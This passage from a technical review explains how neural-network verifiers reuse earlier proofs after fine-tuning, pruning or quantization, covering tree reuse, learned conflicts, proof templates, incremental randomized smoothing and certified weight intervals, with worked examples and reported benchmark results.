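Here N is the number of cases examined so far, n is the number examined under this leaf, and c sets how strongly the formula favours neglected leaves. Suppose c is 0.2, one leaf has a reward of 0.5 after 50 cases, and another has a reward of 0.4 after five. Their values are about 0.58 and 0.65, so the verifier switches to the second leaf. For a case that is still unsettled, the reward is

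σ × depth / K + (1 − σ) × bound / lowest old bound

K is the number of neurons in the network, and σ sets the relative weight of depth and bound. In practice, the bound largely determines the reward. At the default σ of 0.5, fixing ten neurons in a 512-neuron network adds only about 0.01, while the bound term can add 0.5 or more.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using each term alone, which gave average speedups of 7.67 and 5.33. They credit the larger speedup to the bound, but the σ values they list for the two settings are the wrong way round for their formula, so it is unclear which term did better.

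The old search is even more useful if the original network violated the property. The tool in *Improved Incremental Verification for Neural Networks* first checks the cases in which the original network failed. This suits repair, where the main question is whether the known mistake is gone. For the ACAS Xu network that failed the eighth property, a verifier would start with the case that contained the known counterexample. Before that, a developer can run the old counterexample through the repaired network, which takes almost no time.

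A verifier can also use the choices that produced its old bounds as hints, even though the bounds themselves may not hold for the updated network. For example, linear relaxation can use the line a·z as a lower bound on ReLU(z) for any slope a between 0 and 1. The verifier may have spent a long time finding the slope that gives the tightest result. It can safely start from that slope on the updated network, as long as it recalculates the bound.

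### Results for broken and preserved properties

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on the same 1,445 problems as IVAN. For each original network, the table gives the lowest and highest average speedup over ordinary branch and bound among its three updated versions.

| Original network | IVAN | Olive, greedy | Olive, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 1.60–3.59 | 1.75–34.89 | 1.73–35.98 |
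| MNIST, four layers | 1.59–2.92 | 2.15–14.74 | 2.14–14.99 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 1.74–1.79 | 2.31–2.56 | 2.29–2.58 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.88–1.92 | 2.79–3.19 | 2.78–3.21 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.74–1.98 | 2.79–7.51 | 2.78–7.34 |

Both Olive variants had a higher average speedup than IVAN on 14 of the 15 networks. Almost all of this advantage came from properties that the updated network violated. On one such problem, Olive was more than 400 times as fast as IVAN. When the property still held, Olive and IVAN usually took about the same time, because a proof has to cover every leaf regardless of the order.

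The benefit therefore depends on how often updates break properties, and this test may overstate how often that happens. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the size of each input region until the original proof needed a large tree. Such regions tend to lie near the limit of what the network can satisfy, so a small weight change could easily break the property. The largest speedups came from MNIST networks that had lost 12% of their weights, and broken properties are likely to be common in those networks.

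Olive did worse than IVAN on the problems that ordinary branch and bound could not finish in 1,000 seconds. IVAN solved 105 of these, compared with 78 for Olive's greedy variant and 85 for its balanced one. (The published results for two of the networks are identical, possibly because of a copying error, but leaving one out barely changes the comparison.) Olive may do worse because it keeps the verifier's usual rule for choosing new splits, whereas IVAN uses information from the old run about which splits worked. Zhang and colleagues suggest improving Olive's choice of splits in future work, and IVAN's approach looks compatible with Olive's.

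Ordering the leaves didn't prevent the severe slowdowns on heavily pruned CIFAR-10 networks. At 7% and 12% pruning, both variants of Olive were exactly as slow as IVAN. If IVAN were slow only because it bounded many old leaves before it reached one with a counterexample, Olive should have been faster. The cause may instead be a fixed overhead from using the old tree, which would matter most on problems that a fresh search solves almost immediately.

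### Reusing conflicts on the same network

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, whenever the verifier proves that a case contains no counterexample, it records the neuron states fixed in that case as a conflict, such as "neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive". Conflicts must be correct because the verifier uses them to skip cases.

Conflicts remain valid for a later question if that question is a refinement of the earlier one, which requires three things:

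- The network is the same.
- The new input region lies inside the old one.
- Every output that would count as a violation now also counted as one before.

An input that violated the new property with those neuron states would also have violated the old one, and the old proof showed that no such input exists.

Suppose a developer wants the largest distance δ at which a network is robust around an image. The verifier tries 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075. It can reuse conflicts found at 0.1 when it checks 0.05 and 0.075, because those regions are smaller, but it cannot reuse conflicts found at 0.05 when it checks 0.075, because that region is larger.

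The verifier keeps the stored conflicts in a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold together. For each case that the bounds leave unsettled, the verifier passes the solver the neuron states known so far. If they contain a conflict, the verifier drops the case. If they contain all but one part of a conflict, the solver deduces the state of the remaining neuron. Given the conflict above, if neuron 3 is active, neuron 7 must be active too, and the verifier can use this to tighten its bounds.

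In tests on 1,000 MNIST images, reusing conflicts cut the average time to find the largest robust distance from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speedup. Within the time limit, the verifier finished 185 images instead of 160. It recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but they led to a dropped case or a deduction only about eight times. The largest speedup, 1.92-fold, came from 491 problems in which the verifier repeatedly halved an input region and each half inherited the conflicts from the whole. The goal of a third test was to find the smallest set of input features that fixes the classification of a traffic sign. Reusing conflicts produced small sets sooner, but reduced the average set size only from about 849 features to 844.

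The 491 problems came from a training loop for a network that certifies a spacecraft docking controller. In each round, the verifier looks for counterexamples, and the developer retrains the network on any it finds. The verifier reused conflicts from one part of a problem only in other parts of the same problem, so it never used one after retraining changed the weights.

### How a weight change makes a conflict false

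The running example shows what could go wrong if it did. In the original network, h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and o = h1 + h2. The verifier recorded "h1 inactive" as a conflict because o is then at most 1, below the limit of 1.5.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the output to o = h1 + 1.6 h2. At x = −1, h1 is still inactive, but the output is now 1.6. A verifier that reused the conflict would skip every negative x, prove that o is at most 1 for all other x, and report that the property holds.

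With the milder update used earlier, h1 = ReLU(1.1x), h2 = ReLU(−0.9x) and o = h1 + 1.2 h2, the conflict happens to remain true because the output is at most 1.08 when h1 is inactive. But the verifier has to compute that bound to find out, and reusing the conflict was meant to avoid that computation.

Some conflicts remain valid after a partial update. In the original network, h1 and h2 cannot both be active, because x and −x cannot both be positive. This conflict doesn't depend on the output weights, so it remains valid if only the last layer changes. If fine-tuning raises both hidden biases to 0.3, however, both neurons are active at x = 0 and this conflict also becomes false. In general, a conflict derived only from the input region and the frozen layers stays true. To use this, the verifier would have to record which layers each conflict depends on, much as Dafny records which results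 depend on which pieces of code.

POSTECH's proposal to reuse activation properties between similar networks raises the same problem. One such property is that if the fifth neuron in layer 1 is active and the first in layer 3 is inactive, the seventh in layer 5 cannot be active. The planned tool extracts these implications from cases without counterexamples, simplifies them, stores them in a database and uses them to skip cases in later runs. According to the project's description, the conditions for safe reuse are settled, but it doesn't explain how an implication would still hold after the weights change. The researchers are also exploring whether the implications can guide the choice of splits. This would be safe even if an implication had become false, because the verifier would use it only to choose splits, not to skip cases.

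### Rechecking old claims on the new weights

A verifier can also recheck each old claim on the new weights. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) do this in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* with a tool called DeepInc, which extends Marabou, a successor of the solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in *Reluplex*. These SMT solvers combine logical case splits with arithmetic. They write the network and the negation of the property as equations and inequalities, then look for a counterexample, which is a set of values that satisfies all of them.

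The solver closes a case when the possible values in one equation cannot balance. In the running example, a violation with h1 inactive needs o above 1.5, while the network gives o = h2 and h2 is at most 1. DeepInc uses the record of each closed case as follows:

- It fixes the same neurons as active or inactive and computes new bounds from the updated weights.
- It tightens those bounds by linear programming.
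- It checks whether the equations still contradict each other. If they do, the case is closed again.
- If they don't, it starts an ordinary search from that point.

With the milder update, o still can't exceed 1.08 in this case, so the contradiction remains. With o = h1 + 1.6 h2, o can reach 1.6, so the contradiction disappears, and searching this case finds the counterexample at x = −1. DeepInc is therefore sound and complete after any weight change, as long as the architecture stays the same.

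If the original network had a counterexample, DeepInc first searches the leaf that contained it. It then searches leaves that the old run never reached, starting with those that differ from the first leaf in the fewest neuron states. Last, it searches the cases that the old run closed.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepInc on five ACAS Xu networks with random changes of up to 5% in each weight. It was faster than Marabou on 81% of the problems, and Marabou took about twice as long in total. On average, DeepInc closed 86% to 89% of the previously closed cases again without a new search, and this share was about as high for weight changes of 5% as for 0.1%. In the results section, the gain is 61% for properties that held and 4,101% for properties that failed. In the abstract, Yang and colleagues attribute the largest gains to properties that held, but they praise the tool's search for counterexamples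 in the same sentence, so the figures in the results section are probably right.

When a property failed and DeepInc was slower than Marabou, the new counterexample was always in a different case from the old one. When DeepInc was faster, the two counterexamples were in the same case more than 90% of the time. However, none of the network changes in the experiment changed whether a property held, so the results don't show how quickly DeepInc detects that an update has broken a property.

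### Why standard solver reuse doesn't fit

SMT and SAT solvers have supported incremental use for decades, but mainly for problems that grow by adding constraints. Anything the solver has deduced stays true when someone adds a constraint, because the old constraints still apply. Solvers can also attach a switch to each constraint, so that a user can turn off the constraint and everything deduced from it.

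A weight update changes the coefficients in the existing constraints. Yang and colleagues point out that an update may slightly alter every constraint, and conclude that neither reusing deductions nor switching constraints on and off suits this problem. Switching off every altered constraint would remove the whole network. Because the changes are small, the old proof is a good guide, but standard incremental solvers cannot use this.

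Commercial optimization solvers offer warm starts, which do accept changed coefficients. For problems with whole-number variables, such as the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU network, Gurobi's *Warm Start Options* defines a warm start as supplying an initial solution. For verification, that solution would be the input with the worst output on the old network. If the update has broken the property, this input may already be a counterexample. In the running example, x = 1 was one of the original network's worst inputs and became the counterexample after the earlier update that raised the maximum output to 1.76.

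A warm start should help much less with a proof. After the milder update, x = 1 gives an output of 1.1, which shows only that the maximum is at least 1.1. The solver still has to prove that no input gives an output above 1.5, which is usually most of the work. Gurobi's support answer *Reuse a previously optimized model for warm start* similarly explains that if the supplied solution is already the best one, the remaining bottleneck is improving the bound. Even when Bosman and colleagues reused a solver's search tree, with pairs of different networks, about a third of the problems took longer to solve.

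For ordinary linear programs, such as those some verifiers solve at each leaf, Gurobi's preferred warm start is a basis, which records the variables the solver currently expresses in terms of the others. An old basis is safe to reuse because the solver recalculates everything else from the new coefficients, but it may not help much. Yang and colleagues originally had DeepInc restore the old basis for each closed case, but found that this seldom helped and left it out of their experiments.

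## Can one proof cover a network's pruned and quantized copies?

One proof can answer many queries about a copy, but the verifier must first recheck part of it with the copy's weights. Developers who shrink a network often compare several versions before choosing one, and each version needs its own guarantee. Proof templates save time when a property splits into hundreds of similar queries. For networks too large for this kind of verification, a statistical certificate for the original can carry over if the copy nearly always gives the same answer as the original.

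### How a template works

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues introduced templates in *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021), where they used them to answer many queries about a single network. For an image classifier, the steps are:

- The verifier takes an image and lets every pixel vary by up to ε. It tries several values of ε and keeps roughly the largest for which it can prove that the class stays the same.
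- It takes the region that this query reached at an inner layer, say layer 3, and encloses it in a box, with one interval per neuron.
- It scales the box to about the largest size for which it can prove that the remaining layers give a safe output. This box is the template.
- For each later query, it computes bounds only as far as layer 3. If the query's box lies inside the template, the property holds and the verifier stops. Otherwise it continues to the output as usual.

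This is sound for the same reason as Cheng and Yan's layer-by-layer checks. Boxes make the comparison fast because the verifier only compares two pairs of numbers per neuron.

In the running example, the original network is h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), o = h1 + h2, and o must stay at or below 1.5. The template given earlier is h1 in [0, 0.5] and h2 in [0, 1]. A query about x in [−0.5, 0.5] puts both neurons in [0, 0.5], which is inside the template, so the verifier can stop there. A query about x in [0, 1] lets h1 reach 1, which is outside the template. The verifier then continues to the output and finds it is at most 1, so the property holds here too.

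### Many queries about one image

Making a template takes longer than answering one query, so a template saves time only if many queries use it. Patch attacks are a good case, because the attacker can set the pixels in one small square to any values and place the square anywhere in the image. A 2×2 patch fits into a 28×28 image in 27 × 27 = 729 positions, and the verifier has to prove the property for each one.

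A template made by changing every pixel slightly would not contain these patches at the input, because a patch can turn a black pixel white. But each layer mixes its inputs, and by the second or third layer the region for a patch often fits inside the template.

Fischer and colleagues tested this on fully connected classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. With four templates per image, up to 95.0% of the patch positions matched one. A single template matched fewer positions but was faster overall, because each extra template takes time to make and compare. Reuse made patch verification 1.2 to 2 times as fast. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where only about 34% of positions matched.

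Other tests combined small rotations with changes in contrast and brightness. To get precise bounds, the verifier splits the range of changes into many pieces and verifies each one separately. Reuse made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast, and the speedup grew with the number of pieces.

The method saves less work in networks with convolutional layers. Each neuron in such a layer takes input from only a small area of the image, so the effect of a patch spreads slowly. The template then has to be placed at a later layer, which leaves less of the verification to skip.

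### Checking templates again on a copy

A template is a claim about the layers after it, and pruning or quantization usually changes those layers. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, describe a tool called FANC that tests each template on the copy before using it:

- FANC passes each template through the copy's remaining layers and discards it if the output might be unsafe.
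- For each query, it computes bounds from the input to the template layer, again with the copy's weights.
- If the result lies inside a surviving template, the query is finished. If not, the verifier continues to the output.

Both parts of the argument use the new weights, so a bad template can't lead to a false proof, though it can waste time. FANC proves every property that its underlying verifier would prove alone, because it runs that verifier whenever no template matches.

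The fine-tuned network in the running example is h1 = ReLU(1.1x), h2 = ReLU(−0.9x), o = h1 + 1.2 h2. The template above fails on it, because h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 1 give an output of 1.7. A smaller template, with h1 in [0, 0.5] and h2 in [0, 0.7], allows an output of at most 0.5 + 0.84 = 1.34 and passes. Ugare and colleagues also found in practice that templates slightly below the maximum size often worked on more copies.

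A query may also fall outside a template that passes. For x in [0.4, 0.5], the original network gives h1 in [0.4, 0.5], which is inside the smaller template, but the fine-tuned network gives h1 in [0.44, 0.55], which isn't. Repeating the search for a good template on every copy would take too long, so FANC uses a faster correction. It runs the unaltered image through the copy's early layers, draws a small box around the resulting point, and widens the template to include that box.

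Suppose the unaltered input is x = 0.5, for which the fine-tuned network gives h1 = 0.55. A box that extends 0.05 in each direction raises the template's limit on h1 to 0.6. The largest possible output is then 0.6 + 0.84 = 1.44, so the wider template is still valid, and it now contains the query. FANC widens templates before it tests them, so a template widened too far will fail the test. On the quantized networks, widening raised the average speedup from 1.26 to 1.5.

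FANC can also make several templates for one image, each by varying a different part of the image. If some templates don't hold for a copy of the network, others still may. Using several templates made verification 1.04 to 1.27 times as fast on average as using one per image, depending on the property and the type of copy.

### Savings on quantized and pruned copies

Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on four classifiers with 1,400 to 8,960 neurons. All four had special training to resist patch attacks, because the verifier could rarely prove anything about ordinary networks. The researchers stored the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, 16-bit integers or 8-bit integers, and checked five properties on 25 images. The class had to stay the same when an attacker:

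- changed any 2×2 patch
- changed three pixels, for 1,000 random choices of the three
- changed any three of 20 pixels in the center
- rotated the image by up to 5 degrees (MNIST only)
- brightened it (MNIST only)

The table shows the patch results. The last column compares total times for verifying the original and one copy, including the time to make the templates.

| Network | Copy | Templates still valid | Queries matched | Speedup on the copy | Speedup overall |
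|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 16-bit float | 75% | 99% | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 8-bit | 78% | 91% | 2.63 | 1.91 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 16-bit float | 84% | 71% | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 8-bit | 85% | 68% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 16-bit float | 54% | 88% | 1.64 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 8-bit | 28% | 54% | 1.13 | 1.10 |
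| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16-bit float | 48% | 59% | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 8-bit | 47% | 46% | 1.28 | 1.15 |

Across all properties and quantized copies, the median speedup was 1.55. The largest, 4.1, was for brightening on the fully connected MNIST network, where the average time per image fell from 38 seconds to 9. The 8-bit version of the fully connected CIFAR-10 network had the worst results: most of its templates failed, and there was no speedup for random sets of three pixels.

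For pruning, the researchers removed the smallest weights in steps of 10% and checked the patch property after each step. On the fully connected MNIST network, the speedup stayed near 2.8 until 60% of the weights were gone, then fell to 1.09 at 70% and 0.97 at 80%. On the convolutional MNIST network, it was still 1.36 at 80% but fell to 0.97 at 90%. Making the templates once and using them for the original and all nine pruned copies saved 26% to 42% of the total time, depending on the network.

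These failures were much milder than IVAN's, which could make verification of a heavily pruned network 50 times slower. When FANC's templates fail, it runs the ordinary verifier, so the only time lost is what it spent checking and comparing the templates.

Ugare and colleagues suggest a quick test of whether a copy is similar enough to the original. A developer runs some test images through both networks and records the largest relative difference between their values at any layer. On the fully connected MNIST network, this difference rose from 0.10 to 0.16 at the step where the speedup disappeared. The convolutional network also reached 0.16, at 70% pruning, but was still 1.48 times as fast to verify, so a threshold learned on one network may be wrong for another.

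FANC doesn't speed up verification of the most common form of local robustness, in which every pixel may change slightly, because that property needs only one query per image. Its proofs for integer copies also assume that the device converts the weights back to floating-point numbers before calculating, which some low-power chips can't do.

### When a template pays off

In August 2026, Das and colleagues published a study of the limits of templates, with a formula for the speedup. Suppose the network has L layers, each of which takes equally long to bound, and the template comes after layer k. Let ρ be the share of queries that match a template. As a fraction of the time without templates:

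- Every query passes through the first k layers, which takes k/L.
- The queries that don't match also pass through the rest, which takes (1 − ρ)(L − k)/L.
- Making the templates and comparing queries with them adds an overhead v.

The sum simplifies to 1 + v − ρ(L − k)/L, so

speedup = 1 / (1 + v − ρ(L − k)/L)

The overhead depends on the number of templates m and the number of queries r:

v = λm/r + ηm/(Lν)

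Here λ is the time to make one template, measured in full queries, η is the time to compare a query with one template, and ν is the time to bound one layer. If making a template takes as long as ten full queries, the first term is about 1.4% when 729 queries share the template. For a single query the term is 1,000%, which is why FANC can't help with ordinary local robustness.

Take a network with 7 layers, a template after layer 3 and an overhead of 5%. A match skips 4/7 of the work.

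- If 60% of queries match, the speedup is 1 / (1.05 − 0.6 × 4/7), or about 1.41.
- If 5% match, it is 1 / (1.05 − 0.05 × 4/7), or about 0.98, so templates make verification slower.

The break-even match rate is 0.05 ÷ (4/7), or 8.75%. Even if every query matched, the speedup would be only about 2.1, because each query must still pass through the first three layers. If the template were placed after layer 5, the limit would be about 1.3. A template at an early layer could therefore save the most, but queries are least likely to match there.

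### Why some queries don't fit a small set of templates

Das and colleagues explain low match rates in terms of unstable neurons, which are neurons whose input range crosses zero. A neuron that is unstable in a query is also unstable in any template that contains the query, because the template's range is wider. A template for many queries therefore has all of their unstable neurons.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and there are three queries. Neuron 1 is unstable only in query A, neuron 2 only in query B, and neuron 3 only in query C. Each query has one unstable neuron, but a template that covers all the queries has three unstable neurons. Each unstable neuron makes the later bounds looser, so the verifier may be unable to prove the template safe even though it could easily prove each query alone. Using a separate template for each query would solve this but save no work, because no template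 would be reused.

To measure this problem, the researchers calculate the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a chosen fraction of the queries. In the example, 100% of the neurons are stable in at least two of the three queries, but only neuron 4, or 25%, is stable in all three. A sharp drop like this means that different queries make different neurons unstable. A template could still cover some of the queries, but covering all of them would be hard.

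Das and colleagues measured this on 12 networks, each with seven layers of 200 neurons, using six training methods on each of the two datasets. In the first layer, the share of jointly stable neurons usually dropped quickly and few queries matched. Both rates improved in later layers. Networks trained with proved bounds generally had higher match rates than networks with ordinary or adversarial training, but the bound-based methods also differed from each other. At the second layer on MNIST, about 80% of queries matched for one such method and fewer than 60% for another.

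A high share of jointly stable neurons doesn't guarantee matches. In the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or adversarial training, most neurons were stable across the queries, but few queries matched. A neuron can be active in both the query and the template and still take values in the query that fall outside the template's range.

### Deciding whether to use templates

Match rates are hard to predict, so Das and colleagues built FastCert, a tool that measures them first. For each image, it makes one, two or four templates at each promising layer and tries 200 sample queries on them. It then compares the match rate with the break-even rate from the formula and uses templates only at the layers that pass. If no layer passes, FastCert verifies without templates.

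Das and colleagues tested it on properties in which an attacker may change any three pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are about 80 million sets of three. Recent verifiers avoid checking each one by proving larger sets safe, since a network that withstands any change to a set of 100 pixels also withstands changes to any three of them. This still produces a huge number of queries, so the researchers capped them at 75,000 per image and used ten images per network. Each query took only about 4 to 12 milliseconds, so using a template had to take very little time.

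A fixed policy based on earlier work always puts one template at layers 2 and 3. FastCert was faster than this policy in 46 of 48 comparisons, with an average speedup of 1.13. The advantage was clearest on an adversarially trained MNIST network. Only 0.5% of queries matched under the fixed policy, which made verification about 10% slower than using no templates. With the positions FastCert chose, 88.7% matched, and verification was 1.17 times as fast as without templates. The largest speedup on any network was 2.10.

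When templates couldn't help, the fixed policy slowed verification by an average of 10.1%. FastCert slowed it by an average of 1.6%, which was the time spent on the sample queries.

Das and colleagues varied the queries, datasets, architectures and training methods in these tests, but they used each template only on the network it was made on. On a pruned or fine-tuned copy, some templates would fail the safety check, so match rates measured on the original could be too optimistic. FastCert's approach should still work if the developer first rechecks the templates on the copy and then runs the 200 sample queries there. Both steps are worthwhile because match rates varied with the training method, and ordinary fine-tuning of a network trained with proved bounds might make it more like the networks on which few queries matched.

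### Statistical certificates under random noise

Verifiers that compute bounds layer by layer are too slow or imprecise for many large image classifiers. Randomized smoothing, which Qiu and colleagues used to certify fine-tuned models, avoids this because it uses only a network's answers to noisy copies of an image. If the most common answer has probability at least p, the runner-up has at most the remaining 1 − p, and the earlier formula for the certified radius becomes

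R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise. The difficulty is that p must come from sampling, often with 100,000 noisy copies of every image. A pruned or quantized network would normally need all of those samples again.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, describe a way to avoid most of this work, called IRS. It estimates how often the two networks disagree on the same noisy image. Let ζ be an upper bound on that probability. The argument takes two steps:

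- The copy can fail to answer class A only if the original fails to answer A, or if the two networks disagree.
- The original fails with probability at most 1 − p, and they disagree with probability at most ζ. The copy therefore answers A with probability at least p − ζ.

The certified radius for the copy is σ Φ⁻¹(p − ζ), as long as p − ζ is above one half. This estimate is cautious because it counts every disagreement as a lost prediction of class A, even though the copy may sometimes predict A when the original doesn't.

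Estimating ζ takes fewer samples than estimating p because disagreements are rare. For 8-bit copies of two large classifiers, the average ζ was below 1%. Sampling error is greatest for events that happen about half the time. To estimate a probability to within 0.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, a developer needs about 216,900 samples if the true value is 50%, but about 41,500 if it is 5%.

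IRS also saves the original network's outputs and the random seeds that produced the noise, so it can recreate the same noisy images and run only the copy on them. This takes half as long as running both networks on new noise, and the saved data took up less than 2 megabytes in the largest test.

### A certificate carried over to a copy

If σ is 1 and the original network answers A on at least 80% of noisy images, its certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.8), or about 0.84.

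- The developer runs the copy on 1,000 of the same noisy images, and its answer matches the original's every time.
- The true rate of disagreement may still be above zero. If it were 0.7%, a run of 1,000 matches would happen about once in 1,000 attempts. So ζ is about 0.007, with 99.9% confidence.
- The copy therefore answers A on at least 79.3% of noisy images, and its certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.793), or about 0.82.

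If the estimate of p also has 99.9% confidence, the new certificate holds with at least 99.8% confidence, since either estimate could be wrong. Sampling the copy from scratch would give a weaker result for the same effort. If the copy classified 800 of 1,000 noisy images as A, the developer could conclude with 99.8% confidence only that the true share is at least about 76%, which gives a radius of 0.71.

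The radius shrinks more when the networks disagree more. If ζ were 0.08, the average for a large ImageNet classifier after pruning 20% of its weights, the radius would fall from 0.84 to 0.58. It also shrinks more when p is close to 1. If the original network classifies 99.5% of noisy images as A, subtracting 0.7 percentage points reduces the radius from 2.58 to 2.26. Images with such a high p need relatively few samples anyway, so IRS samples the copy from scratch when p is above a threshold of about 99%.

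### How much sampling it saves

The headline speedup of 4.1 comes from an 8-bit copy of ResNet-110, a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, with σ = 1. Ugare and colleagues had certified the original with 100,000 samples per image. On 500 test images, IRS reached the same average certified radius for the copy in 0.71 hours, compared with 2.91 hours from scratch. On ImageNet, with a 50-layer classifier, IRS was 1.24 to 1.33 times as fast as certifying from scratch, and the longer of the IRS runs took more than 40 hours.

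Less noise reduces the benefit, because more images then have p close to 1. With σ = 0.25, the average speedup for quantized CIFAR-10 networks was 1.29 to 1.42. Heavier pruning also reduces the benefit. The table shows average speedups at σ = 1, from tests that used only 10,000 samples per image for the original network.

| Network | 8-bit weights | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
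| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 2.65 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

A larger stored sample can increase the speedup considerably. When the researchers certified the 20-layer network with a million samples, the speedup for its 8-bit copy rose to 5.85. But IRS can't certify a larger radius for the copy than the stored one, even if the copy is more robust. In one test on the 20-layer network, sampling from scratch worked better once the developer could draw more than about 70% of the original number of samples.

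Devices limited to integer arithmetic can't use these certificates. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, point out that standard smoothing adds continuous noise, which requires floating-point arithmetic. Rounding the noise introduces errors that the proof doesn't account for. They prove a separate guarantee for discrete noise, which lets these devices run the smoothed classifier. Their method certifies the quantized network directly and doesn't reuse an earlier certificate.

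The more recent *SimCert*, by Li, Song and Li, gives a probabilistic guarantee that a pruned or quantized network behaves like the original.

IRS should also apply to fine-tuned networks, although its published tests cover only quantization and pruning. Its proof uses only the two networks' answers, so the weights can change by any amount and the networks' neurons don't have to match. IRS could even work for a network retrained from a new random start if it has the same classes as the original and rarely disagrees with it. In the example with p = 0.8, a ζ of 0.10 would reduce the radius from 0.84 to 0.52, and a ζ of 0.30 or more would leave no certificate.

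## Can a whole region of weights be certified at once?

Yes, but for deep networks the regions that current methods can certify are often very small. Before fine-tuning, the verifier treats each weight as an interval instead of a fixed number and proves the property for every combination of weights within those intervals. Afterward, the developer only has to check that each new weight lies inside its interval, which takes two comparisons per weight, without running the verifier again.

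### Intervals for the weights

Ordinary interval propagation multiplies a fixed weight w by a value z that can vary. To certify a region of weights, the verifier must let w vary too. The product wz takes its smallest and largest values at the ends of the two intervals, so the verifier only has to compare four products. If w lies in [−0.2, 0.3] and z in [1, 2], the products are −0.2, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, so wz lies in [−0.4, 0.6]. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule layer by layer. In each layer, the verifier adds the product intervals to the interval for the bias, then continues as it does with fixed weights.

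In the running example, the original network is h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), o = h1 + h2, and o must not exceed 1.5. Suppose each of the four weights can vary by up to 0.2, and the verifier still splits the input range at 0.

- For x in [0, 1], the weight into h1 is at most 1.2, so h1 is at most 1.2. The weight into h2 stays negative, so h2 = 0. The output weight is also at most 1.2, so o is at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.
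- For x in [−1, 0], h1 and h2 swap roles, and o is again at most 1.44.

Every network in this box satisfies the property. The fine-tuned network, h1 = ReLU(1.1x), h2 = ReLU(−0.9x), o = h1 + 1.2 h2, is in the box because none of its weights moved by more than 0.2, so we know it satisfies the property without a new calculation.

If every weight can vary by r, the bound is (1 + r)². It stays within the limit of 1.5 as long as r is at most √1.5 − 1, or about 0.225, which matches the 22% growth per layer that the best stored limit allowed. A better verifier couldn't certify a larger r, since the output reaches (1 + r)² at x = 1 when both weights on the path through h1 equal 1 + r. As before, the weights in one layer can vary more if those in the other vary less.

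This box keeps the biases at 0, so it excludes the earlier update that raised both hidden biases to 0.3, even though that network also satisfies the property. The developer has to verify any network outside the box some other way. But repeated updates don't use up the margin as they do when the verifier bounds one difference after another. The developer can fine-tune the network any number of times as long as the final weights are inside the original box.

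### Which inputs and which weights?

A claim that a network is "certified against weight changes" may cover every input in a region or only a few sampled inputs. The table compares both kinds of guarantee with an ordinary proof.

| Inputs covered | Weights covered | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Every input in a region | One setting | o ≤ 1.5 for all x in [−1, 1], with the original weights |
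| A list of sampled inputs | Every setting in a region | o ≤ 1.5 at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with each weight free to vary by 0.73 |
| Every input in a region | Every setting in a region | o ≤ 1.5 for all x in [−1, 1], with each weight free to vary by 0.22 |

Checking only the three sampled inputs makes the certified box more than three times as wide, but the wider box contains unsafe networks. For example, if both weights on the path through h1 rise to 1.7, the output at x = 1 is 2.89. To carry over an old guarantee about a whole input region, the developer needs a certificate that covers all the inputs and all the weights together.

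A guarantee at particular inputs is enough when only those inputs matter. A counterfactual explanation, for example, is advice to a rejected loan applicant about what to change to be accepted, and it should remain correct after the lender updates the model. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) bounds the output at the suggested input for every model in a box of weights. In one small example, the output stays between 0.5 and 0.58, so the suggestion works for all those models. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) assumes that fine-tuning moves each layer's weights by at most a small distance δ. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't enforce this limit, so a developer would have to measure the distance afterwards.

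Other guarantees concern average performance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) certifies regions of weights in which a model's expected accuracy stays above a threshold, and estimates that accuracy from a sample.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Suppose a weight w can vary by r around w₀, and the value z that it multiplies can vary by s around z₀. Their product can then differ from w₀z₀ by up to

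|w₀|s + |z₀|r + rs

An ordinary proof has only the first term, the uncertainty passed on from earlier layers. When the weights are also uncertain, every layer adds the other two terms, and later layers multiply the result.

If a neuron has 50 incoming values, all exactly 1, and each weight can vary by 0.01, the neuron's input can vary by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Suppose the next layer receives 50 values that are centred on 1 and can each vary by 0.5, through weights of size 0.1 that can also vary by 0.01. The input to each neuron there can vary by 50 × (0.05 + 0.01 + 0.005) = 3.25, more than six times as much as in the previous layer.

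Some of this growth is real. In the running example, a network in the box does produce an output of 1.44. The rest arises because interval arithmetic loses the correlations between neurons.

Linear bounds keep some of these correlations. With an uncertain weight they must also enclose the product wz, for which Wicker and colleagues use McCormick's inequalities. One of these follows from multiplying two quantities that are never negative:

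- (w_max − w)(z − z_min) ≥ 0
- Expanding and rearranging gives wz ≤ w_max·z + z_min·w − w_max·z_min.

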